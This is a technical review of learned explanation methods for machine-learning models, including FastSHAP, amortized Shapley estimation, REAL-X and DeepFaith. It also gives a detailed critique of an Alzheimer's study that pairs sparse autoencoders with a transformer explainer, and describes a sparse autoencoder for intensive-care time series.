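Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four public tables with 12 to 96 fields, covering income, bank marketing, bankruptcy and news articles. They ran KernelSHAP until it converged and used the results as the correct values. FastSHAP needed one pass through the explainer per case. To match its accuracy on three of the tables, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per case, and the most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500.

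These figures exclude training time, which the team measured on images. On one dataset, training took 694 minutes, after which 1,000 explanations took 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes per 1,000, so the learned explainer would take less time overall, including training, after about 1,500 images. Integrated gradients took only 0.91 minutes per 1,000, so the learned explainer would need about 800,000 images to overtake it. A learned explainer therefore saves time mainly when the alternative is sampling. It isn't needed for the three-field patient, because an exact Shapley calculation takes eight model runs.

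### Evidence from text and heartbeats

Text is harder because it has more inputs to score and the models are slower. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) studied versions of BERT, an early encoder model, on restaurant reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It first showed how unreliable sampling can be. With 200 model runs per review, two KernelSHAP calculations that differed only in their random seed had a rank correlation of 0.16 and shared about one of their top five tokens.

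They then calculated more reliable reference scores by averaging over 25 random orders of the tokens, and trained another BERT model to predict these scores directly. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the reference scores on new texts.

| Method | Reviews | Sentence pairs | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 runs | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.5 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 runs | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33 seconds |
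| KernelSHAP, 8,000 runs | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123 seconds |
| Learned explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 | Under 0.05 seconds |
| Reference method, new seed | 0.84 | 0.75 | 184 seconds |

The explainer was about as accurate as sampling three random orders for the reviews and two for the sentence pairs. This accuracy is good for the time it takes, but the rankings still differ considerably from the reference. When Yang and colleagues masked the tokens with the highest scores, the learned explainer identified influential tokens better than KernelSHAP with 200 runs but worse than with 2,000.

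A trained explainer always gives the same scores for the same text, but explainers trained on the same data with different random seeds give somewhat different scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.76. Computing the training scores is also slow. About 5,000 reviews were enough for good results, but scoring them would take a data-centre GPU about 255 hours at the reported speed. FastSHAP avoids this step, but an adapted version reached a correlation of only 0.18 on the reviews. Memory limits put it at a disadvantage by allowing only 32 partial texts per example.

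A more recent clinical test has a similar result. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains neural networks that classify heartbeat recordings, in one case also using the patient's age and sex. Its slow method removes part of a heartbeat by generating a plausible replacement, then scores the parts with a grouped version of Shapley values. This takes 2.7 to 12.5 seconds per case, while a trained explainer takes 9 to 35 milliseconds. The table gives the rank correlation between each part's score and the change in the output when that part is removed.

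| Data | Slow method | Trained explainer | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | 0.556 | −0.114 |
| Synthetic signals with extra fields | 0.921 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.646 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.463 |

The trained explainer lost little on ordinary heartbeats but much more on the synthetic signals. An earlier version, trained with FastSHAP's objective, failed on the synthetic data, with correlations of about −0.18 and 0.00. Menadjiev and colleagues suggest that the classifiers' responses there were too close to noise for an explainer to learn. The newer version learned from the slow method's scores, as Yang and colleagues' explainer did. It also had a different design and received extra information about how the classifier responds when parts of the signal are hidden, so it is unclear which change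 helped.

### Selecting fields that preserve the prediction

L2X and INVASE choose fields instead of scoring them. A selector network receives the full record and decides which fields to show. A predictor network receives only those fields and predicts the outcome. Training adjusts both networks together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\left[\log q_\theta(y\mid m(x,s)) - \lambda\,|s|\right]$$

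Here s is the selection of fields, m(x, s) is the record with all unselected fields hidden, and y is the outcome. The first term favors accurate predictions, and the second is a penalty of λ for each field shown. INVASE uses this penalty and selects fields individually, while L2X sets a maximum number of fields in advance.

The selector receives the whole record before it chooses fields, so its choice of fields can encode the answer. The chosen fields can therefore be enough for an accurate prediction even if they are not the important ones. Suppose patients are ill exactly when their creatinine is above 1.5, and age has no effect.

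| Age | Creatinine | Outcome | Field shown | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1.8 | Ill | Age | Ill |
| 41 | 1.8 | Ill | Age | Ill |
| 74 | 0.9 | Well | Creatinine | Well |
| 41 | 0.9 | Well | Creatinine | Well |

The predictions are perfect and each explanation has only one field, but the explanation for every ill patient is age, which has nothing to do with the illness. The predictor has learned to predict illness whenever age is visible, whether the value is 74 or 41.

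A selector that always showed creatinine would be as accurate as one that encodes the prediction in its choice of field, and would show the same number of fields, so the objective does not favour it. The objective can even favour the encoding, because a selector that shows age for ill patients and nothing for healthy ones is just as accurate and shows fewer fields on average.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that this problem is general. If the fields fully determine the outcome and there are at least as many fields as possible outcomes, the best solution under a penalty like INVASE's shows at most one field per case. When the outcome is uncertain, the selector can encode a probability in its choice of fields. There are more than a million ways to choose from twenty fields, enough to represent almost any risk estimate.

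The problem also occurs in practice. L2X learned to classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel's value gives almost no information about which digit someone wrote, but the selector can encode the digit by choosing a different pixel position for each one.

Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a field that determines which other fields matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging may best predict the risk of death; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can show the predictor the heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from that choice, so the selector never has to include troponin in the explanation.

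### REAL-X and EVAL-X

REAL-X prevents this by training the predictor on random selections, in which each field has a 50% chance of being visible:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\left[\log q_\theta(y\mid m(x,r))\right]$$

The selection r is random, so it contains no information about the outcome, and the predictor has to use the values. The selector then learns to choose fields that help this predictor. In the creatinine example, a predictor that receives only an age can only guess, so showing age no longer works as a code for "ill".

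EVAL-X uses a predictor trained in the same way to test other methods' selections. On the four patients in the table, this predictor would be right for the two healthy ones and guess for the two ill ones, for an expected accuracy of 75%. Training a new predictor on the selector's own choices would not reveal the problem, because the new predictor could learn the code too.

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, a control similar to REAL-X except that it trains the selector and predictor together. The fourth column comes from synthetic data in which one field determines which others affect the outcome.

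| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | Deciding field shown | Average rank from radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 35.0% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 41.1% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24.3% | 3.57 |

With EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy on the ten digits falls almost to chance. On chest X-rays from a dataset where about half the patients had enlarged hearts, its accuracy at identifying the condition similarly falls from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X.

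The EVAL-X comparison favours REAL-X because REAL-X's selector was trained using a predictor that was itself trained in the same way as EVAL-X. The synthetic data provides more independent evidence because the deciding field is known. REAL-X always selected that field, though 10.7% of the fields it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

The radiologists' ranking is also independent of EVAL-X. Two radiologists looked at 50 X-rays and ranked the methods by whether the visible regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. They ranked REAL-X first almost every time. This ranking measures plausibility. The networks were trained on the diagnoses, so the selections show which regions help predict the diagnosis. To explain a hospital's existing model, researchers would have to train REAL-X on that model's predictions instead.

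FastSHAP is not vulnerable to this kind of code, because its training combinations are random and do not depend on the explainer's scores, but other learned explainers may be. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the coefficients of a separate linear model for each patient could encode the prediction in those coefficients. Selectors can also choose sparse autoencoder features instead of fields, as a concept selector for intensive-care records does.

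### Combining existing explanations

When attribution methods disagree, one option is to train a network to merge their explanations. An explanation optimizer for image classifiers applies several standard methods to an image and averages their explanations, giving more weight to methods that scored well on ten validation cases. A network then takes the separate explanations and the average as input and outputs a new explanation.

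The training loss combines three measures. Faithfulness, with a weight of 0.5, is the correlation between the total score of the removed pixels and the change in the prediction. Complexity, with a weight of 0.3, is lower when a few pixels have most of the total score. Similarity to the weighted average, with a weight of 0.2, discourages trivial solutions. Mamalakis and colleagues use a transformer version of the optimizer in their study of cognitive decline.

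The developers tested the original on 596 brain scans, in which the classifier detects a particular fold, and on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It beat every individual method on faithfulness and complexity. But its average faithfulness was only a little above 0.20 on the scans and 0.17 on the photographs, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for just 4% of the variation in how the prediction changes.

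The complexity result may also be less impressive than it sounds. The developers report averages below 12.15 on the scans. If they used natural logarithms, an explanation that scored every point in a 64 × 64 × 64 scan equally would have a complexity of 12.48, so an explanation with a value near 12.15 would still be spread over much of the scan.

Averaging the methods' scores, with fixed or learned weights, gave results similar to those of the individual methods. Only a network that could reshape the scores more freely did better. This suggests that the improvement came mostly from training on the two metrics rather than from evidence shared by the standard methods. The optimizer also saves no time, since it needs the explanations from all the standard methods as input.

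DeepFaith uses existing explanations only for training. Guo and colleagues begin by applying up to 14 methods to each training case and removing near-duplicates. They then score the remaining explanations on ten faithfulness metrics and discard any that falls below a cutoff on even one. A transformer learns from the explanations that remain, using two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}$$

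The first loss, pattern consistency, is low when the transformer's scores resemble the retained explanations. The second, local correlation, is low when the total score of a set of removed inputs correlates strongly with the change in the prediction. The weight α starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the transformer is trained first to imitate the retained explanations and then to improve on them.

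Guo and colleagues compared DeepFaith with other methods on 12 combinations of data and model, covering images, text and tables. They ranked the methods on each of the ten metrics and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith had the best average rank on ten of the combinations and tied for best on the other two, both on news text. It was also faster than the other methods. On a table of health survey data, DeepFaith took 0.12 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 2.8 for integrated gradients and 37.6 for KernelSHAP.

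Both losses seem necessary. On the health survey, the correlation between removed scores and changes in the prediction was 0.79 with both losses, 0.67 with the imitation loss alone and 0.75 with the correlation loss alone.

The health survey is an easy test, however, because the table seems to contain the answer. The model predicts a person's age group, and DeepFaith ranks age as the most important field. The baselines were also weak. Guo and colleagues gave KernelSHAP and LIME only ten samples per explanation, and Yang and colleagues found that even 200 samples produced unstable rankings on text.

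### Unfamiliar patients and updated models

An explainer learns from the patients in its training data, so for a patient with a rare disease it may output scores that would suit a more common disease. Rerunning the explainer doesn't reveal the error, because it outputs the same scores each time. Sampling methods can also be inaccurate for such a patient, but rerunning them with another seed can reveal the uncertainty.

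There is little evidence on how serious this is for clinical tables. Yang and colleagues applied an explainer trained on restaurant reviews to another sentiment dataset, where its rank correlation with the reference was about 0.50, slightly higher than that of KernelSHAP with 100 samples. They still advise against explaining predictions on unfamiliar data without checking the results. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) warns that explainers trained jointly with a predictor can also become unfaithful on unfamiliar data.

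A FastSHAP-style explainer's scores should add up to a known total, and a large gap before the correction is a warning sign that takes little compute to check. For the invented patient, the uncorrected scores added up to 0.44 instead of 0.50. An unusually large gap suggests that the explainer works poorly for that patient, but a small gap is only weak evidence that it works well, because errors in different fields can cancel out.

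Once trained, DeepFaith produces explanations from the patient's record alone, without using the model it explains. If a hospital updates its risk model but keeps the old explainer, the explanations will stay the same, even if the new model no longer uses troponin. For the same reason, an ordinary randomization test doesn't work on such an explainer. Researchers have to train a new explainer on the randomized model and see whether its scores differ.

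### Training on the metric used for judgment

The evaluations of the explanation optimizer and DeepFaith share a weakness, because both use metrics that the methods were trained on. A good score shows that the training worked, even on new cases, but the explanations may be no better in ways these metrics don't measure. The other methods in the comparison were not trained on the metrics.

Menadjiev and colleagues show how much this can matter by testing their slow method in two ways. One test replaced part of a signal with a plausible generated segment, as the method itself does. The other spliced in a cruder replacement that could make the signal unrealistic. The numbers are again correlations between scores and changes in the output.

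| Method | Synthetic, generated | Synthetic, spliced | Heartbeats, generated | Heartbeats, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL, slow method | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |

GRAIL does far better than the other two methods when the test uses generated replacements. With spliced replacements, it comes last on both datasets, although the gap on heartbeats is small. GRAIL's ranking in a study that reported only one test would therefore depend on which test it was. Generated replacements are more realistic, but the test that uses them isn't neutral, because GRAIL calculates its scores using the same replacements.

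An engineer can reduce this problem by evaluating the explainer with a method of hiding values that was left out of training. If the explainer learned from records in which the median replaced hidden values, the engineer can also evaluate it on records with those fields deleted. Deletion could reveal that the model relies on which clinical tests staff ordered, which the explainer could not have learned from the median-filled records.

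## The Alzheimer's study that combines sparse autoencoders with a learned explainer

Mamalakis and colleagues combine both approaches on patient tables serialized as text. They fine-tune a language model to recognise cognitive decline, score its activations with six standard attribution methods, repeat the scoring on SAE features, and train a second network to merge the results. They hypothesize that attribution scores become more stable, simpler and more informative about the diagnosis as the model's representation becomes more monosemantic. The study appeared in January 2026 and was revised in June.

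### The classifier and its accuracy

The researchers used each ADNI participant's first visit and kept only columns that were at least 80% complete. This removed medication, genetic and laboratory data, and left 74 fields covering demographics, vital signs, everyday function, and tests of memory, drawing and language. After turning each row into sentences, they fine-tuned six encoders, including BioBERT, a model for biomedical text. ModernBERT performed best, and they then applied it to BrainLAT without further training.

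| Task | Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired or control | ADNI | 72% | 0.84 |
| Impaired or control | BrainLAT | 55% | 0.58 |
| Three classes | ADNI | 65% | 0.79 |
| Three classes | BrainLAT | 40% | 0.44 |

About 59% of the ADNI participants are impaired, so a model that always predicted "impaired" would be 59% accurate on a test set with the same mix. The BrainLAT test sets have classes of equal size, so guessing would be 50% accurate with two classes and 33% with three. The classifier is therefore modestly useful on ADNI and close to guessing on BrainLAT.

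One reason is that the two datasets have different fields. The BrainLAT records contain two cognitive tests, the MoCA and the INECO Frontal Screening, and demographics, but they lack the word lists, clock drawings and questionnaires that the model learned from. BrainLAT therefore differs from the training data in its patients, countries and questions.

Fine-tuning the whole model on BrainLAT raised accuracy to 84% and 69%, but the researchers left this version out because they wanted to test explanations on unfamiliar data. Those accuracies may be too high because the team filled in some missing BrainLAT values, including ages, according to the person's diagnosis. If a missing age became 71 for a patient with Alzheimer's disease and 67 for a control, the model could infer the diagnosis from the filled-in age.

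### The SAE and the six standard methods

All the explanations start from ModernBERT's 22nd and last layer. The six methods are feature ablation, the raw size of the activation, layer conductance, Gradient SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation. Each produces 512 scores, one per token position. For the SAE versions, the researchers score the features and trace the scores back to the input with the chain rule. Their appendix uses the decoder's directions where the chain rule requires the encoder's derivatives, and the two agree only if the encoder and decoder share directions.

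The chosen SAE is a TopK model with 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 numbers in an activation. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 200,000 tokens, about eight per feature. O'Neill and colleagues used about 50 million tokens for dictionaries of similar size and larger. The ADNI text is also repetitive, because most of the wording is the same for every patient and only the values change.

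The team preferred TopK to three other variants partly because its plots separated impaired people from controls most clearly. That suggests the features carry information about the diagnosis, but a feature that mixed poor memory, old age and a slow pulse would also separate the groups. The researchers did not label individual features or test whether each responds to one concept, so "monosemantic" describes their goal for the SAE, not a measured result.

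### The Transformer Explanation Optimizer

The learned explainer is the Transformer Explanation Optimizer (TEO), an adaptation of the earlier image optimizer. It begins with a weighted average of the six methods' scores:

$$\bar{\phi} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\,\phi^{(k)}$$

The researchers set each method's weight using its scores for relative input stability (RIS), relative output stability (ROS) and sparseness, but they give no formula for the weights. TEO learns to approximate the weighted average.

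TEO is an encoder-decoder transformer. The main text describes its input as the original record, but the appendix gives it seven numbers per token position, which would match the six methods' scores plus their average. If so, TEO, like the image optimizer, saves no computation. The team also tried a diffusion version, which learns to recover explanations from noise.

According to the appendix, the decoder may receive the target itself during training, and it receives zeros when no target is available, as for a new patient. This is risky because a network that can copy the target during training is less likely to learn how explanations depend on the patient. It could then produce much the same scores for everyone when the target is missing.

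Training minimises a loss with four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\mathrm{RIS}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{\mathrm{ROS}} + \lambda_3\,G + \lambda_4\,\frac{1}{512}\sum_{t=1}^{512}\left(\hat{\phi}_t - \bar{\phi}_t\right)^2$$

Here G is sparseness, and the last term measures the distance between TEO's scores and the weighted average. The best weights were 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5.

Minimising the first three terms favours worse explanations by the study's own criteria. The study treats low RIS and ROS as good, but 1/RIS and 1/ROS shrink as RIS and ROS grow, so minimising these reciprocals favours unstable explanations. Minimising G favours spread-out explanations, although the study treats high sparseness as good. The appendix repeats the formula unchanged. The table applies it to the study's own results for impaired people in ADNI, leaving out the similarity term.

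| Method | RIS | ROS | Sparseness | Sum of the first three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 5.61 | 16.93 | 0.33 | 0.068 |
| TEO | 5.05 | 16.35 | 0.42 | 0.080 |
| TEO with SAE | 1.62 | 12.93 | 0.27 | 0.112 |

The most stable method has the worst loss. The mistake may have come from the image optimizer, which rewarded high faithfulness and low complexity. Replacing faithfulness with RIS and ROS, and complexity with sparseness, reverses the meaning of each term unless the signs also change.

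The error may be only in the formula and not in the code. In that case, the researchers trained TEO on the same three measures they used to judge it, so its good scores partly result from that training. If the code follows the formula, TEO became stable for some other reason, such as producing similar scores for every patient.

### The UMAP constraint

A third version, TEO-UMAP, adds a penalty meant to make explanations follow a common pattern across patients. UMAP is a method for drawing data in two dimensions so that similar points stay close together. For each token position, the researchers take the scores of a group of patients, use UMAP to turn each score into a point with two coordinates between 0 and 1, and add the penalty

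$$\lambda_5\sum_i (u_{i1} - u_{i2})^2$$

The penalty is zero when every point lies on the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal.

The axes of a UMAP plot have no fixed meaning, so this penalty partly depends on the plot's arbitrary rotation. Two patients at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) have a total penalty of 0.72. Rotating the plot by 90 degrees moves them to (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), where the penalty is zero, although the distance between them is the same.

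Mamalakis and colleagues checked the constraint by applying PCA to the explanations for people with late mild cognitive impairment, and found that the explanations lay roughly along a line. This confirms that the penalty worked as designed, but not that patients should share a pattern, since two people can receive the same prediction because of different fields.

### Results on stability and sparseness

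The table gives the results for impaired people in the two-class ADNI task, without and with the SAE. Lower RIS means more stability.

| Method | RIS, no SAE | RIS, SAE | Sparseness, no SAE | Sparseness, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 14.30 | 21.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Layer conductance | 12.40 | 5.63 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Feature ablation | 23.15 | 23.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gradient SHAP | 5.62 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
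| Gradient times activation | 5.61 | 5.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.62 | 5.62 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Diffusion optimizer | 9.28 | 9.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| TEO | 5.05 | 1.62 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

TEO with the SAE is by far the most stable. The values appear to be natural logarithms, which is how Agarwal and colleagues plotted these measures, so the drop from 5.05 to 1.62 means the ratio is about 31 times smaller.

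The results for the six standard methods mostly don't support the hypothesis that SAEs make attribution more stable. Only layer conductance clearly improved, and its RIS for controls was already 5.65 without the SAE. Raw activation became much less stable, and the other four methods hardly changed. Sparseness fell or stayed about the same for every method.

The flat results for the gradient methods are suspicious. Their ROS stays near 16.93, the value traced earlier to scores that change by 100% while the model's output stays the same. For controls, the ROS of gradient times activation without the SAE is identical to more than ten decimal places in every measurement. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the SAE makes no difference to gradient methods.

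The software may be part of the reason the output didn't change. The researchers used the default settings of Quantus, which add random noise to the input. The Quantus documentation lists RIS as suitable for images, tables and time series, but not for text. Noise added to a token's ID could disappear when the ID is rounded back to a valid token, so the model would receive the same record as before.

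If the output did not change, ROS can be converted into the typical percentage change in a score. On ADNI, ROS exceeds RIS by about 11.3 for gradient times activation, TEO, and TEO with the SAE, which is consistent with an unchanged output in all three cases. The typical change in a score would then be about 100% for gradient times activation, 56% for TEO and 2% for TEO with the SAE. The claim that TEO with the SAE produces scores that barely change under this noise is therefore well supported.

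RIS also penalizes sparse explanations because it uses percentage changes. A score that goes from 0.00001 to 0.001 rises by 9,900%, though both values are negligible. Feature ablation has the highest sparseness and the worst RIS, perhaps because so many of its scores are close to zero. The trade-off between stability and sparseness that the study describes may partly result from this arithmetic.

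TEO's stability could also mean that its scores depend little on the patient's record, like those of the constant explainer described earlier, whose sparseness would never vary. Without the SAE, TEO's sparseness has a standard deviation of 0.0003, compared with 0.038 for gradient times activation. This isn't proof, because different explanations can be equally sparse. A simple test would be to give TEO the records of two very different patients and compare its scores, but the study does not report one.

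The three-class task shows the downside of the UMAP constraint. The table gives RIS, and the researchers did not run the SAE-free version on BrainLAT.

| Group | TEO | TEO with SAE | TEO-UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, controls | 4.81 | 1.55 | 5.11 |
| ADNI, early impairment | 4.83 | 2.16 | 5.11 |
| ADNI, late impairment | 5.09 | 2.26 | 5.10 |
| BrainLAT, controls | – | 5.75 | 5.55 |
| BrainLAT, frontotemporal dementia | – | 5.54 | 5.56 |
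| BrainLAT, Alzheimer's disease | – | 4.94 | 5.46 |

TEO-UMAP, which also uses the SAE, is no more stable on ADNI than TEO without an SAE. Its sparseness returns to about 0.40 to 0.42, close to that of TEO without an SAE. The constraint cancels nearly everything the SAE changed, so it is hard to see what the combination adds.

On BrainLAT, the advantage of TEO with the SAE mostly disappears in the three-class task, and TEO-UMAP is slightly more stable for controls. In the two-class task, TEO with the SAE does even better than on ADNI, with an RIS of 0.68 for impaired people and 0.47 for controls. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret this as robustness to unfamiliar data. But the classifier is close to guessing there, and stable explanations are not obviously a good sign when the model fails. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* warns that explanations can be unfaithful on unfamiliar data,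 which a stability score would not reveal.

One of the BrainLAT results seems to be a duplicate. For impaired people in the two-class task, TEO-UMAP has the same average RIS, ROS and sparseness on both datasets to at least five significant figures. The standard deviations differ by a factor of about 1.155, as they would if both were calculated from the same four numbers, with one formula dividing by four and the other by three. ROS exceeds RIS by 10.9 in both rows, a gap typical of the BrainLAT results but not the ADNI ones, so BrainLAT results most likely ended up in the ADNI table. The match also suggests that the standard deviations describe four batches rather than the 200 people mentioned in the ADNI table's caption.

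The significance tests add little. Mamalakis and colleagues report tiny p-values for the effect of the SAE across methods, but the "overall" figures for controls are identical to those for the diffusion optimizer alone. In these tests, they also count a decrease in sparseness, which they call complexity here, as an improvement, contradicting the rest of the study. Several of the smallest p-values they present as evidence of greater stability come from decreases in sparseness.

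### The fields that the explanations single out

The researchers sorted the tokens into nine groups, such as demographics and clock drawing, to find which parts of the record matter most. They applied PCA to the explanations, rescaled the first component to 0–1 and treated tokens above 0.6 as important. The table shows the three groups with the highest values in each case. The numbers appear to be the share of each group's tokens that passed the threshold, and the TEO column appears to be the version with the SAE.

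| People | TEO | TEO-UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, two-class | Everyday function 0.11, word learning 0.02, all others 0 | Everyday function 0.36, demographics 0.33, delayed recall 0.32 |
| Impaired, two-class | Everyday function 0.13, word learning 0.12, naming animals 0.12 | Reading 0.50, everyday function 0.35, demographics 0.33 |
| Controls, three-class | Word learning 0.88, clock drawing 0.87, reading 0.80 | Word learning 0.72, clock drawing 0.67, naming animals 0.66 |
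| Early impairment | Clock copying 0.38, delayed recall 0.36, everyday function 0.31 | Delayed recall 0.40, reading 0.40, naming animals 0.36 |
| Late impairment | Delayed recall 0.24, word learning 0.22, everyday function 0.22 | Everyday function 0.43, delayed recall 0.40, reading 0.40 |

A questionnaire about tasks such as paying bills and shopping measures everyday function. This measure and the memory tests both appear often, as a dementia specialist would expect. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that their method can identify a minimal set of useful tests, which would shorten assessments.

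The versions of the explainer give very different results. For impaired people in the two-class task, the reading test has a share of zero under TEO but the highest share under TEO-UMAP, so a clinic that followed TEO would drop the test that TEO-UMAP ranks first. Shares under TEO also vary by task. Among controls, the share for word learning rises from 0.02 in the two-class task to 0.88 in the three-class task.

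Many of the rankings are also close. Under TEO-UMAP, seven of the nine groups for two-class controls have shares between 0.29 and 0.36, and the study gives no margin of error. For late impairment under TEO, the written summary lists word learning, everyday function and clock drawing but omits delayed recall, which has the highest share in the study's table. The reading test is a single field whose shares are all multiples of 0.1, as they would be if it had ten tokens, so its share of 0.50 may be based on five tokens.

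More basically, the model may never have received some of these fields. The explanations cover 512 token positions, but the researchers' estimates of field lengths add up to 785 tokens. By those estimates, the 512th token falls in the middle of a test of connecting numbers in order, before the fields for delayed recall, reading and everyday function. The full text has about 3,050 characters, so it would fit only if tokens averaged about six characters, and the researchers assumed four.

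If the text was cut off, the tokens labelled "everyday function" came from another part of the record, and the main clinical finding is a labelling error. Even if the text fitted, token positions vary between patients because "never married" and "divorced" can differ in token count, so an analysis that treats position 300 as the same field for everyone will mix neighbouring fields. Grouping each patient's tokens by field before comparing patients would avoid both problems.

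Even if the rankings are correct, the researchers would need to retrain the classifier on only the selected fields and check how much accuracy it lost before concluding that a clinic could drop the other tests.

### The ChatGPT evaluation

The researchers used ChatGPT-5.1 instead of clinicians to judge the explanations, testing whether it could tell impaired people from controls using the highlighted tokens. They made one file for each class, with the records in the first column and the tokens highlighted by TEO, TEO with the SAE, and TEO-UMAP in the other columns. They then asked ChatGPT which file showed the disease and what each method had highlighted.

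ChatGPT chose the right file for all three methods in both two-class experiments. In the three-class experiment, it correctly ordered the files from healthy to severe for the two methods that use an SAE, but found no useful pattern for the method without one. The researchers take this as evidence that the SAE makes explanations more clinically meaningful.

However, the first column contained the full text of every record, including the test scores, so ChatGPT could have identified the impaired group without the highlights. The file numbers also matched the order of severity, with 0 for controls. Each experiment produced one answer covering all three methods, so the results for the three methods were not independent. The study did not include a file with random highlights, which would have been an easy control condition.

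The published answers also differ from the researchers' account of them. According to the main text, TEO without the SAE focused on irrelevant details such as "instruction counts". But ChatGPT's answer for ADNI refers to "intrusion counts", the number of wrong words a person recalls in a memory test, which is a reasonable sign of impairment. According to the same answer, this version also helped by drawing attention to the worst cognitive results.

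According to the appendix, ChatGPT considered the ADNI pattern more typical of late-stage than early impairment. The published answer suggests early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment with memory loss, which is closer to the truth because the ADNI group labelled "AD" has mild cognitive impairment. In the three-class experiment, ChatGPT described the highlights from TEO with the SAE as almost empty for controls and denser for sicker people. It seems to have ranked the files more by the amount of highlighting than by the medical content of the highlights.

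### The missing test of faithfulness

Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a deletion test. The appendix adds results for every method, the PCA check, the significance tests, training curves and many example explanations, but none of these measures whether the highlighted fields affected the prediction.

TEO's training doesn't fill this gap, because its loss has no term for faithfulness, unlike the losses of the image optimizer and Guo and colleagues' DeepFaith. TEO's scores are linked to the classifier's reasoning only by their similarity to the average of six methods' scores, and those methods may themselves be unfaithful. The study also doesn't report how close TEO's scores come to that average.

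Mamalakis and colleagues describe stability and sparseness as first-level measures, and plan to involve clinicians, add measures of uncertainty and validate the method at other centres. A quicker check would be a deletion test on whole sentences of the ADNI records, with randomly chosen sentences as a control. Running the same test on plain feature ablation would show whether the SAE and the optimizer find anything that this much simpler method misses.

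## A feature dictionary with a learned selector for intensive-care records

Yeo and colleagues developed the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE), which also pairs an SAE with a learned explainer, and their evaluation includes deletion tests. TI-SAE explains models of clinical time series, not general language models, although some of the time-series models read a record as tokens. The data cover 28,626 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, with up to 135 variables, such as creatinine and heart rate, many of them measured repeatedly.

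Yeo and colleagues explain five models:

- A "discrete" transformer reads each measurement as one token with a binned value, much like a coded-record model.
- A pretrained version of the same transformer first learns to forecast the next two hours of values.
- STraTS, from Tipirneni and Reddy (2021), in *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series*, also has one token per measurement but uses the exact time and value instead of bins.
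- *HyMaTE* (2025) combines attention with Mamba, a design that processes long sequences efficiently.
- BAT, from *Bi-Axial Transformers* (2025), applies attention across both times and variables.

All five predict death about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87. Their AUROCs for readmission are only 0.61 to 0.65, so the readmission explanations describe weak predictions.

### A dictionary of variables and time windows

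*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary SAEs often find features that respond to one token or a very short stretch of text. A clinical pattern such as failing kidneys involves several measurements over many hours. TI-SAE therefore requires each feature to specify a few variables and the hours when it is active.

The method arranges the model's activations in a grid, with one row per hour and one column per variable. The value of feature k at hour t is

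$$A_k(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v O_{t,v}\,W_{k,v}\,(h_{t,v}\cdot d_k)+b_k\Big)$$

Here h is the activation for variable v at hour t, and O is 1 if staff measured that variable then and 0 otherwise. The direction d_k determines what the feature responds to, and W determines which variables it uses. The encoder can use at most five variables per feature, and the decoder at most three.

A small network then places four bell-shaped time windows, the "islands" of the name, on each feature's activity:

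$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A window centred on hour 24 (μ) with a width of 3 hours (σ) keeps 100% of the feature's activity at hour 24, 61% at hour 27 and 14% at hour 30. A feature has the same variables for every patient, but its windows differ between patients.

With 1,280 features, each patient has 5,120 candidate windows. The SAE keeps 128 of them, chosen mainly by how active the feature is in each window, and learns to rebuild the grid from these. This stage does not use the patients' outcomes, but it does use some medical knowledge, because a penalty encourages each feature to draw its variables from one of ten groups, such as kidney or breathing measurements.

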